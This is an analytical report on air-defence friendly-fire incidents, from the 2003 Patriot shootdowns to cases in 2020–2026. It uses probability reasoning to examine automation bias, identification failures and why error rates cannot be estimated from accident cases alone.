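Crist said he would correct the order that labelled all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies. Fogarty proposed exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners and transmit civilian codes. Crews would then practise holding fire as well as shooting, and the Navy could measure both false alarms and misses.

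Both Fogarty and Crist called for research on stress in command centres. The Navy later funded Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a programme that studied how teams decide when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous, and how training and displays could help them. According to a thesis summarised in The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655*, stress dominated research on the incident by 1992. The thesis instead examined the organisation and its circumstances. This broader view seems right, because stress may explain why a sailor misread a number, but not why ships had little information about airline traffic or why they had only one radio that could reach airliners and it could take an hour to retune.

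### How often such errors happen

A single investigation cannot establish how often such errors occur, and the counts in this one give very different estimates. At the rate Fogarty recorded, about 90,000 commercial flights a year passed through the area, and US ships shot down one airliner during roughly the first year of the escort mission. Adding Flight 655 to the previous month's 150 challenges gives one wrongful shootdown in 151 challenges, or one in three if only challenges to airliners are counted.

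Even the middle figure is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 28. It is probably too high, because the count ends with the disaster that prompted it. The day before the disaster, the cruiser USS Halsey warned away two Iranian aircraft. Nobody reconstructed that encounter second by second, so there is no way to tell whether the Halsey's crew read the altitude correctly or made the same mistakes as the Vincennes crew and had more time to notice them.

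## Case report: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, who misreported what their computers had correctly recorded, the Patriot crews believed incorrect information from their computers.

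Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary. But crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The United States deployed up to 40 batteries, and four allies deployed another 22. UPI (2003) reported that more than 1,000 aircraft flew over Iraq every day.

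### False missile tracks before the war

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes what Riggs saw as a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. Soldiers were watching what their screens showed as an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. They told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often, the missiles on their screens corresponded to no real object.

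*"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes a report by Riggs that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared before and during the invasion. If there were 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, the number that Patriot crews engaged, only about 4% of all the tracks were real. The crews must have dismissed nearly all the false tracks, so they did not fire at everything the computer classified as a missile.

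Crews had little help in telling false tracks from real ones. A battery in Jordan had the same problem before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army information paper (Douglas, 2003), confirms that Patriot sites did not share information about such anomalies. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise on them.

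### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards the battery. The crew queried its IFF, received no reply and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

The Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), reports that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because its programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. The descending Tornado met these criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria would have reduced false alarms, but might have missed a type of missile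 that intelligence officers did not know Iraq had.

The Tornado's IFF had also failed, most likely because it lost power. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The airmen could follow the procedure for returning without IFF only if they knew about the fault.

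The computer used a missing IFF reply as one of its criteria for identifying a missile. If the crew took the missing reply as confirmation of the computer's label, they counted the same evidence twice. The evidence was also weak, because the encrypted Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly" in Iraq, according to the Defense Science Board, as it had in many exercises. If it failed on 1% of the war's roughly 41,000 coalition flights, and Iraq fired one anti-radiation missile, there would be about 410 friendly flights without a reply for one missile without a reply. Even if a missile was 100 times as likely as an aircraft to follow a path like the Tornado's, the chance that the object on that path was a missile would be only about 20%.

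The battery was also isolated, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider air picture and had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, but they may not have mattered much if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole transponder. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) points out that the battery relied on a single source of identification, which failed.

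The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the time as less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the time until the supposed missile would arrive and the time the crew had to act. A minute might have been long enough to call through the neighbouring battery, but ten seconds would not have been.

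### The F-16

A day later, on 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but injured nobody, Fox News reported. He had assumed the radar was Iraqi, according to The Register (2004). Riggs was with the battery, whose soldiers at first thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire.

The pilot's mistake was also a false alarm, since he attacked a friendly radar that he thought was about to fire at him. A warning that a radar has locked on is much better evidence of danger when pilots can trust friendly batteries not to shoot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the military analyst Lambeth as saying that Patriot radars had forced several allied pilots into evasive manoeuvres and frantic calls to radar control planes. After the Tornado shootdown,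 a pilot might reasonably have feared a Patriot as much as an Iraqi missile.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. Patriot's computer could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from a mission near Karbala. A Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile to its battalion's command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, detected what seemed to be the same missile and calculated that the missile was heading towards it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes US Central Command's finding that these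 reports made all three crews "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

The second report may have added little evidence that the target was a missile. Suppose each battery's report of a missile has a likelihood ratio of 50, and there are about 4,600 friendly flights for every missile. Two independent reports would raise the chance of a real missile to 35%. If the second battery repeated 80% of the first one's false alarms, the chance would be a little over 1%.

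The officer directing the battle at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the officer wanted only to prepare to fire, but had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, killing White. According to Central Command's summary, however, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right, a precaution meant to add a human decision failed because the order that prepared the launchers also removed the last barrier to firing.

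The crew could have pressed a tab on the screen to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs's sources told him that the Patriots launched before anyone could check. At another battery, about 100 miles to the south, the label on the screen for the second F/A-18 in White's flight changed from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile. Officers there had orders to launch, but they were farther from the supposed missile and so had more time. They waited to examine the data, and the pilot survived.

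### Two explanations for the F/A-18 track

The Defense Science Board attributed White's death to misclassification, meaning that Patriot detected his aircraft but labelled it a ballistic missile. Hawley gave the same explanation in 2007 but wrote in 2017 that electromagnetic interference between radars had created a track where there was no object. Patriot's newest interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. In this account, the seeker detected no missile and homed in on White's F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

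Each version has some support. An Army history said electronic interference could have contributed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. But the second F/A-18 also began to appear as a missile on a Patriot screen, which fits misclassification better. The question may never be settled, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working, according to Riggs.

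The two explanations call for different remedies. If Patriot mislabelled a real aircraft, a working IFF or a check of the aircraft's speed could have revealed the mistake. If the track was false, an IFF query aimed at it might have received no reply even though White's transponder was working, and the track could have had a missile's speed. Engineers would need to prevent the interference or change the software to detect it. A test that counted only how often Patriot mislabelled friendly aircraft would miss false tracks.

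### Why 0.005% and 18% are both correct

Over 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights). The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1, although 41,000 divided by nine is closer to 4,600. The table shows the two shootdowns as a share of three totals.

| What is counted | Total | Share that were wrongful engagements |
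|---|---|---|
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible pairings of a sortie with a battery | About 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| US Patriot engagements | 11 | 18% |

The false alarm rate was 0.005% per sortie, which is what a pilot would want to know before take-off. But 18% of engagements were wrong, which matters more to an officer deciding whether to trust the next engagement. Bayes' rule connects the two figures. If Patriot engaged every missile it should have, an engagement was 20,500 times more likely for a missile than for a friendly sortie. Multiplying that by the prior odds of 9 missiles to 41,000 friendly sorties gives odds of 9 to 2, so 82% of engagements were right. For 99% to be right with the same traffic, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 450,000 sorties.

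The Board estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The 41,000 sorties and 60 batteries allow up to 2.5 million pairings of a sortie with a battery, though no aircraft flew past every battery. At that upper limit, if each pairing had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a shootdown, the chance of at least one shootdown in the war would be about 91%. At one in ten million, it would still be 22%. An ordinary test programme could not measure error rates that low.

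Both percentages are uncertain because there were so few engagements. Two wrong engagements in 11 are compatible with a long-run rate from about 2% to 52%. The 82% also leaves out threats that Patriot did not engage. According to the Army history, Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, and Patriot crews did not engage 14 of them. Four were out of range and one exploded after launch. The history did not fully explain the other nine, though it implied that at least three were heading somewhere harmless. If all nine were threats that Patriot should have stopped, its hit rate was only 50%, rather than the 100% that the nine successful engagements suggest.

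### What the Army already knew

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". During the war, 40 American batteries had 11 engagements in 30 days. At that rate, an average battery would have waited more than three months for one.

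Hawley led the laboratory's study. His team read the classified inquiries, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They found that a series of earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000 and made simulated attacks on friendly forces in another in April 2002. Engineers did not fully fix the misclassification problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not include information about it. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could.

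The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training emphasised what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills", and units often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training. Douglas found that preparing for standard qualification tests limited units' ability to carry out their real missions, and that soldiers knew little about how the data they loaded into Patriot affected an air battle.

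Hawley blamed automation bias, the tendency that the experiments with soldiers and students measured. This is plausible for the Tornado, but it doesn't fully explain what the other batteries did. Crews had rejected many false missiles by the time White died, and the day after, the battery that shot him down held its fire when 15 missiles appeared on its screen at once. Riggs's sources said that the track on 2 April looked unlike any false one the crew had seen. The crew may have learned to recognise the usual false alarms but not to doubt a more convincing one.

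The laboratory's study also worked backward from two disasters. Most of the 40 American batteries had similar training but shot down nobody, so poor training cannot fully explain why these two crews fired. The study's conclusions were not entirely hindsight, however, because Hawley had warned against automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". An updated version, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), cites experiments in which more reliable automation did more harm when it failed.

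### Whether to blame the operators

The Army's inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because they had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley objected that the inquiry was judging the evidence with hindsight, and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, in a culture that rewarded it. He traced the mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

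Central Command found that the battery that shot down the Tornado was not negligent and had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In White's case, Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

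The officers who spared the second F/A-18 show that a crew with the same training could question the computer. But they had time to look, and it would be unfair to expect the same of people who thought a missile was seconds from hitting them. Punishing such a mistake would also show other crews that a false alarm could end their careers, which might make them hesitate over a real missile without making them any better at recognising one.

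### Taking Patriot out of the fight

After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, began requiring batteries to get its specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote that this in effect removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for batteries to get permission. No battery fired again during the war, and no more missiles came that the batteries needed to stop.

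Some people outside the armed forces thought the Pentagon should have acted sooner. Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of Patriot, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that commanders should have stood the system down until they knew why it was shooting down planes.

Waiting for permission to engage could have been dangerous if Iraq had kept firing. Crews had only about 90 seconds to detect and engage a short-range FROG-7 missile, according to the Arms Control Association. If permission took 60 seconds, they would have had about 30 seconds for everything else. Commanders credited the first Patriot interception of the war with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

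A rough calculation shows that the case for the restriction depended on how many missiles it would let through and how many people each would kill. Patriots shot down two aircraft in the first 14 days. At that rate, they would have shot down about two more in the remaining 16 days and killed three or four airmen. If each missile that got through killed 20 soldiers on average, the restriction would save lives only if it let through fewer than about one missile for every six such wars. It could let three through without increasing the total number of deaths if each killed one person on average.

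The lower figure is closer to what happened, since the Iraqi cruise missiles that Patriot crews did not engage caused no casualties. But commanders feared chemical warheads, which could have killed many more people. The restriction was therefore a reasonable risk if commanders expected few further missiles, but it would have been a poor one before an attack on a crowded base.

### Changes to IFF, software and training

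The British inquiry's reviewer recommended that a ground station check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every kind of IFF failure. The ministry was already carrying out the inquiry's recommendations when it published the summary. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to fix Mode 4, give aircraft safe corridors home, connect Patriot better to other radars and give operators more control over firing. These measures would have helped the Tornado most, but better IFF and safe corridors would have done less to protect White if the track was false.

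The Army rewrote Patriot's software and tested a larger command post that would take firing decisions away from the two soldiers in each battery's van. It modelled the new post on the command centres of Aegis cruisers. More people and information can help a crew notice an error, but the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, had both when it mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

In the 2006 test of these changes, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The soldiers in the test had finished their training without meeting its performance goals, so it was hard to tell how much of the problem came from the software. The formal request to release the software mostly ignored these problems.

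By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considered perhaps the most important change. It had also added more oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's labels. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 continued to occur in tests, especially when events did not follow the test script. The Air Force still controlled permission to fire.

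### The case for automatic mode

Neither Hawley nor the Board wanted to abolish automatic operation. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, people may be unable to keep up, and an operator who checks every track could let some missiles through. For example, if 20 missiles arrive together and a crew has 90 seconds to deal with them, an operator who spends 15 seconds on each can check only six.

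A heavy attack also raises the base rate. If Patriots had engaged ten times as many Iraqi missiles in 2003, with the same air traffic and the same number of mistakes, 90 engagements would have been right and two wrong. The share of wrong engagements would have been about 2% instead of 18%, but Patriots would still have shot down two friendly aircraft.

This argument is weaker if the attack causes more false alarms, for example because more radars are operating and interfering with one another. The Defense Science Board also expected future wars to involve missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time, which would make it harder to clear the sky of friendly aircraft. Reserving automatic mode for ballistic missiles would not solve the problem, since the battery that killed White was already using it that way.

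Large missile attacks are possible. In June 2025, American and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated an Iranian ballistic missile attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar with no casualties among either country's personnel, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). A commander expecting such an attack could keep friendly aircraft away and use automatic mode only while the danger lasted. To know when the sky was clear of friendly aircraft, the batteries would need reliable communications, which the battery that shot down the Tornado lacked. Everyone giving orders would also need to know which mode the launchers were in.

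## Case reports: mistaken shootdowns and missed attacks since 2020

Since 2020, air-defence crews and pilots have continued to mistake friendly or civilian aircraft for attackers, and personnel at a base in Jordan failed to recognise an attacking drone. The table summarises five cases. Official investigators have published findings on the first three, but much of the information on the last two comes from anonymous officials.

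| Case | Threat at the time | What sensors and identification systems showed | Who classified the object | Time available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 752, January 2020 | Iran expected American retaliation | Misaligned radar showed a target heading for Tehran | Missile operator | Under a minute | 176 killed |
| Tower 22, January 2024 | Warning 90 minutes earlier | Unknown object on radar | Nobody assessed it | About 4 minutes | 3 killed, more than 70 wounded |
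| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | Houthi attack that night | Faulty IFF and data link, jets marked "unknown" | Ship's crew, relying on its systems | Enough, according to investigators | One jet destroyed, one narrowly missed |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026 | Iranian attacks under way | Not public | Reportedly a Kuwaiti pilot | Not public | Three jets destroyed, all six crew survived |
| F-16 near Hormuz, December 2026 | Recent Iranian drone and missile threats | Not public | Not public | Not public | One jet lost, pilot survived |

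### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq. Its air defences were on alert for retaliation, but the government had left the airspace open to airliners.

Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. In its 2021 final report, the country's civil aviation authority blamed a chain of mistakes. Soldiers had moved the missile unit without realigning it with north, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away to the northwest therefore looked like a target approaching Tehran from the southwest. The operator tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the required permission about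 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft. An Iranian general had earlier said the operator had only ten seconds to decide.

A single alignment error can produce several signs of an attack that seem independent. The target appeared to be heading for the capital and to be off the airport's departure route, and its course would not have matched any flight plan. An operator who counted these as three independent pieces of evidence would greatly overestimate the chance of an attack.

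A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but it complained that Iran had offered little evidence for its account. If that account is right, the operator himself classified the airliner as hostile, using a display that was wrong because other soldiers had made a mistake. Closing the airspace would have protected the airliner even with the same radar and operator.

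### The drone attack on Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia struck Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan near the Syrian and Iraqi borders. This was a missed attack, the opposite error from the false alarm that led to the shootdown of Flight 752.

Anonymous officials gave two early explanations. Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, reported that the base might have confused the attacking drone with an American drone returning at the same time. But an official told The Washington Post that the base had probably not detected the drone at all because it flew low.

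The final investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained through a freedom of information request, does not fully support either explanation. At about 5:31 a.m., the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The watch team and the base's surveillance camera were following the American drone as it came in to land. Nobody assessed the unknown object, and the explosion came about four minutes later. The soldiers told investigators that they had not seen the attacker on their screens, only two objects they dismissed as birds or as too far away to matter.

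The friendly drone seems to have distracted the team, and investigators did not conclude that anyone had mistaken the attacking drone for it. A better way to identify friendly drones would have helped little, because the team was looking elsewhere. The radars also did not classify objects as drones, so a person had to notice the unknown track and decide what it was.

About 90 minutes before the attack, an intelligence report warned the team of militia posts on social media about targeting US forces. The base's second-in-command told the watch team to "stay vigilant", but an enlisted leader was in charge that night and the team did not feel it had the authority to make important decisions. Investigators also cited exhaustion and poor drills. Higher-level commanders had considered the base to be at lower risk. Four months before the attack, they had denied its request for a system that could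 shoot down drones, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training.

The most useful response to an alarm would have been an order to take cover, which requires much weaker evidence than an order to fire. If a missed attack were 5,000 times as bad as waking the base's 350 people for nothing, the order would be worth giving whenever the chance of an attack was above about 0.02%. But if the radar picked up 20 unexplained objects a night, mostly birds, and each one triggered the order, people would soon be too tired to work or would stay in bed. The team needed to check each object quickly before giving the order, but the camera that could have done this was pointing at the friendly drone.

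### USS Gettysburg and the F/A-18s

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Its crew had mistaken both for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The Navy released a redacted report on its investigation a year later.

The cruiser Gettysburg directed air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser reached the Red Sea on 18 December and took no part in planning the carrier's air strikes on Yemen three days later. The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships against drones and missiles. The change surprised the cruiser's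 captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise concerns, Marine Corps Times reported.

The attack was real, and the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

Several of the systems that could have identified the jets were working badly:

- Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening.
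- The ship's IFF had intermittent faults. It sometimes displayed old replies, failed to show Mode 5 replies, or failed to match its information with the network that combines radar data from different ships and aircraft.
- The cruiser had to reduce its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- The radar aircraft overhead also had trouble with its radar.

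The crew on duty did not know the IFF was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

At 11:25 p.m. GMT, the cruiser fired at the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft and was about to land. Its two crew members watched the missile turn towards them and ejected. The ship fired at a second jet within about a minute. That pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

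A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the cruise missile was supposed to be, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* adds that investigators thought the admiral in command should have prevented the second shot. He would have had about a minute to recognise the mistake and get an order to the cruiser.

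### What a missing IFF reply was worth

A missing IFF reply is good evidence of a threat only if the ship usually receives replies from friendly aircraft. Suppose that 2% of friendly jets fail to answer when the ship's IFF works, and that a cruise missile never answers. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a jet. If the ship's equipment misses half of all friendly replies, silence is only about twice as likely from a missile.

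If one missile approached for every ten returning jets, a crew that thought its IFF was working would estimate an 83% chance that a silent track was a missile. With the faulty equipment, the true chance would be 17%. The crew's calculation would be reasonable, but it would use a likelihood ratio 25 times too high.

The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed was even more damaging. It ruled out returning jets, so the crew would expect anything approaching to be hostile even before checking the IFF.

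A fault on the ship can also make it misidentify several jets in a row. If each jet had an independent 2% chance of failing to reply, three in a row would fail only once in 125,000 times. Three silent tracks are therefore much more likely to be either a salvo of missiles or jets whose replies the ship cannot read than three separate failures. The crew could tell these two apart by querying an aircraft they knew to be friendly, such as their own helicopter, at the start of every shift. If they saw no reply, they would know to ignore silence from other tracks until they had fixed the fault.

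### Equipment and crew errors

The investigation concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". It found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the mistake, and that "multiple data points" should have shown the jets were friendly. Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). This resembles automation bias, although the crew's belief that the systems were working did as much harm as any label on the screen. Press accounts do not make clear whether a person or the software first labelled the jets as missiles.

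The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. It does not mention the IFF or Link 16 faults, which makes the shootdown look like human error alone. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. They also described 15 changes to training. Both the faults and the crew's actions contributed to the shootdown, because the faults made the jets look suspicious and the crew fired without using the other evidence that they were friendly.

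### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirms that "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service also listed the jets as friendly-fire losses. None of these official statements explains how the mistake happened.

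The more detailed account comes from unnamed sources. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the jets. People familiar with the incident also told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that a ground-launched missile was no longer the leading theory. Janes called the single-F/A-18 claim uncorroborated. Videos appear to show a fighter attacking at close range, but TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* reports that nobody had confirmed their authenticity.

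If the reports are right, a pilot probably made the final identification, perhaps after ground radar operators had told him to expect an enemy. It is not clear whether the F-15Es had their IFF on. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a defender should first query an aircraft's transponder and, if there is no friendly reply, identify the aircraft by sight. He added that flying without a transponder reply does not amount to hostile intent.

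The three losses may also have come from one mistake. A pilot who decided that the first jet was Iranian could have assumed the same of the two flying with it, which is the "guilt by association" that US doctrine warns about. If so, counting three independent misidentifications would exaggerate how often pilots make them.

### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

An American F-16 went down off the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026, and its pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, US Central Command attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft", according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). Central Command called the assessment preliminary and said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to ships and American forces.

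An anonymous US official went slightly further and said that American forces had fired on the F-16, according to The Daily News' *‘Incorrect targeting’ cited in US jet crash* (2026). Slayton (2026) wrote in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it was unclear whether anything had directly hit the jet. Iran's armed forces blamed another American F-16, but Central Command has not named the type of aircraft. It also has not said whether a pilot misread the evidence, a sensor or computer mislabeled the jet, or a missile meant for a drone homed in on the jet.

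The Pentagon also announced that it would use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire" for all attacks by friendly units on US or allied forces. The new term gives no more information about the cause than the old one. Researchers who count such incidents from official records will have to search for both terms.

None of these five investigations has publicly established that a classifier mislabeled an object without human involvement, as Patriot's computer did with the Tornado in 2003. The recent cases are therefore better evidence about how people act on missing or misleading data than about the accuracy of automatic classification.

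### Drones that resemble friendly aircraft

Small attack drones can fly at about the same speed and height as friendly surveillance drones, and both may lack IFF. This lowers the sensitivity (d') of any defender, human or machine. If d' falls from 2 to 1 and the threshold stays halfway between the average scores for attackers and friendly aircraft, the share of attackers missed and the share of friendly aircraft flagged both rise from 16% to 31%. Moving the threshold to bring misses back to 16% would flag half of all friendly aircraft.

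An attacker can also imitate a friendly drone's timing. The Tower 22 investigators thought the militia might have expected the American drone to land at about that time and programmed the attack to coincide. The base could have made this harder by varying landing times or by having one person watch for other tracks during each landing.

The same loss of sensitivity affects friendly pilots. The Gettysburg's crew mistook jets returning to a carrier for cruise missiles, which also fly towards ships. Speed and altitude might have helped the crew tell them apart, but a jet preparing to land flies low, and its course alone is weak evidence of its intent.

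### How a recent attack affects the threshold

All four mistaken attacks on aircraft happened during or soon after enemy attacks, or when the defenders expected an attack. The Wall Street Journal's source said Kuwaiti officials were on edge because drones had just entered their airspace, including one that killed six American service members at a port. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the deadly strike happened the day before.

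It is reasonable to lower the threshold somewhat after an attack, because attacks often come in groups. If a recent attack raises the base rate from 1 in 1,000 tracks to 1 in 50, the earlier detector (d' of 3, with a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm) at its new best threshold catches 96% of attackers instead of 77%, but flags about 10% of friendly aircraft instead of 1.2%. A frightened crew that acted as if one track in five were hostile would flag a third of friendly aircraft and catch only three or four more attackers per hundred.

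The cases do not show whether the defenders lowered their thresholds too far, or at all. Crews fire many more missiles when they are under attack, so most mistaken shots would happen then even if their thresholds stayed the same. Tower 22 is a partial counterexample, since its watch team did not treat an unknown object as a threat despite a recent warning. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing crews the same tracks after a simulated attack and after a quiet period.

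### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

Like the earlier accident investigations, these cases became public because something went wrong, and the reports leave out similar decisions that ended well. The available totals don't count those decisions either. The head of US Central Command said on 3 March 2026 that 200 fighters had taken part in the war and carried out 2,000 strikes. The three F-15Es amount to 1.5% of the fighters, or one for every 667 strikes, but calculating a false alarm rate would require the number of friendly aircraft that Kuwaiti defenders saw and had to identify. A chart in the Gettysburg investigation shows that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, but not how often ships fired, since a ship might fire several missiles at one attack or none at another.

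The number of mistakes depends on what counts as one. The Gettysburg targeted three friendly jets, fired at two and destroyed one. In its first announcement, Central Command mentioned only the jet that went down. In February 2024, a German warship fired at an American MQ-9 drone by mistake, but a radar malfunction kept the missiles from reaching it, Business Insider reported. A list of lost aircraft would omit that error and any others that nobody noticed.

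The selection of cases can also make ordinary problems look like causes. If IFF faults were present in 80% of mistaken shootdowns and on 80% of uneventful nights, their presence would not indicate a higher or lower risk. If they were present on only 10% of uneventful nights, a mistaken shootdown would be about 36 times as likely on a night with a fault as on one without. The Gettysburg's IFF had failed repeatedly, and other ships had similar problems, so there must have been many nights with a fault and no shootdown, which investigators would need to count to estimate the risk.

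To calculate error rates, armed forces would need to record:

- every engagement, including missiles that missed, and whether the target was really hostile, which gives the share of engagements that were correct;
- every friendly or civilian track that an alert unit could have engaged, which gives the false alarm rate;
- every enemy attack within reach, including those that nobody detected or fired at, which gives the hit rate;
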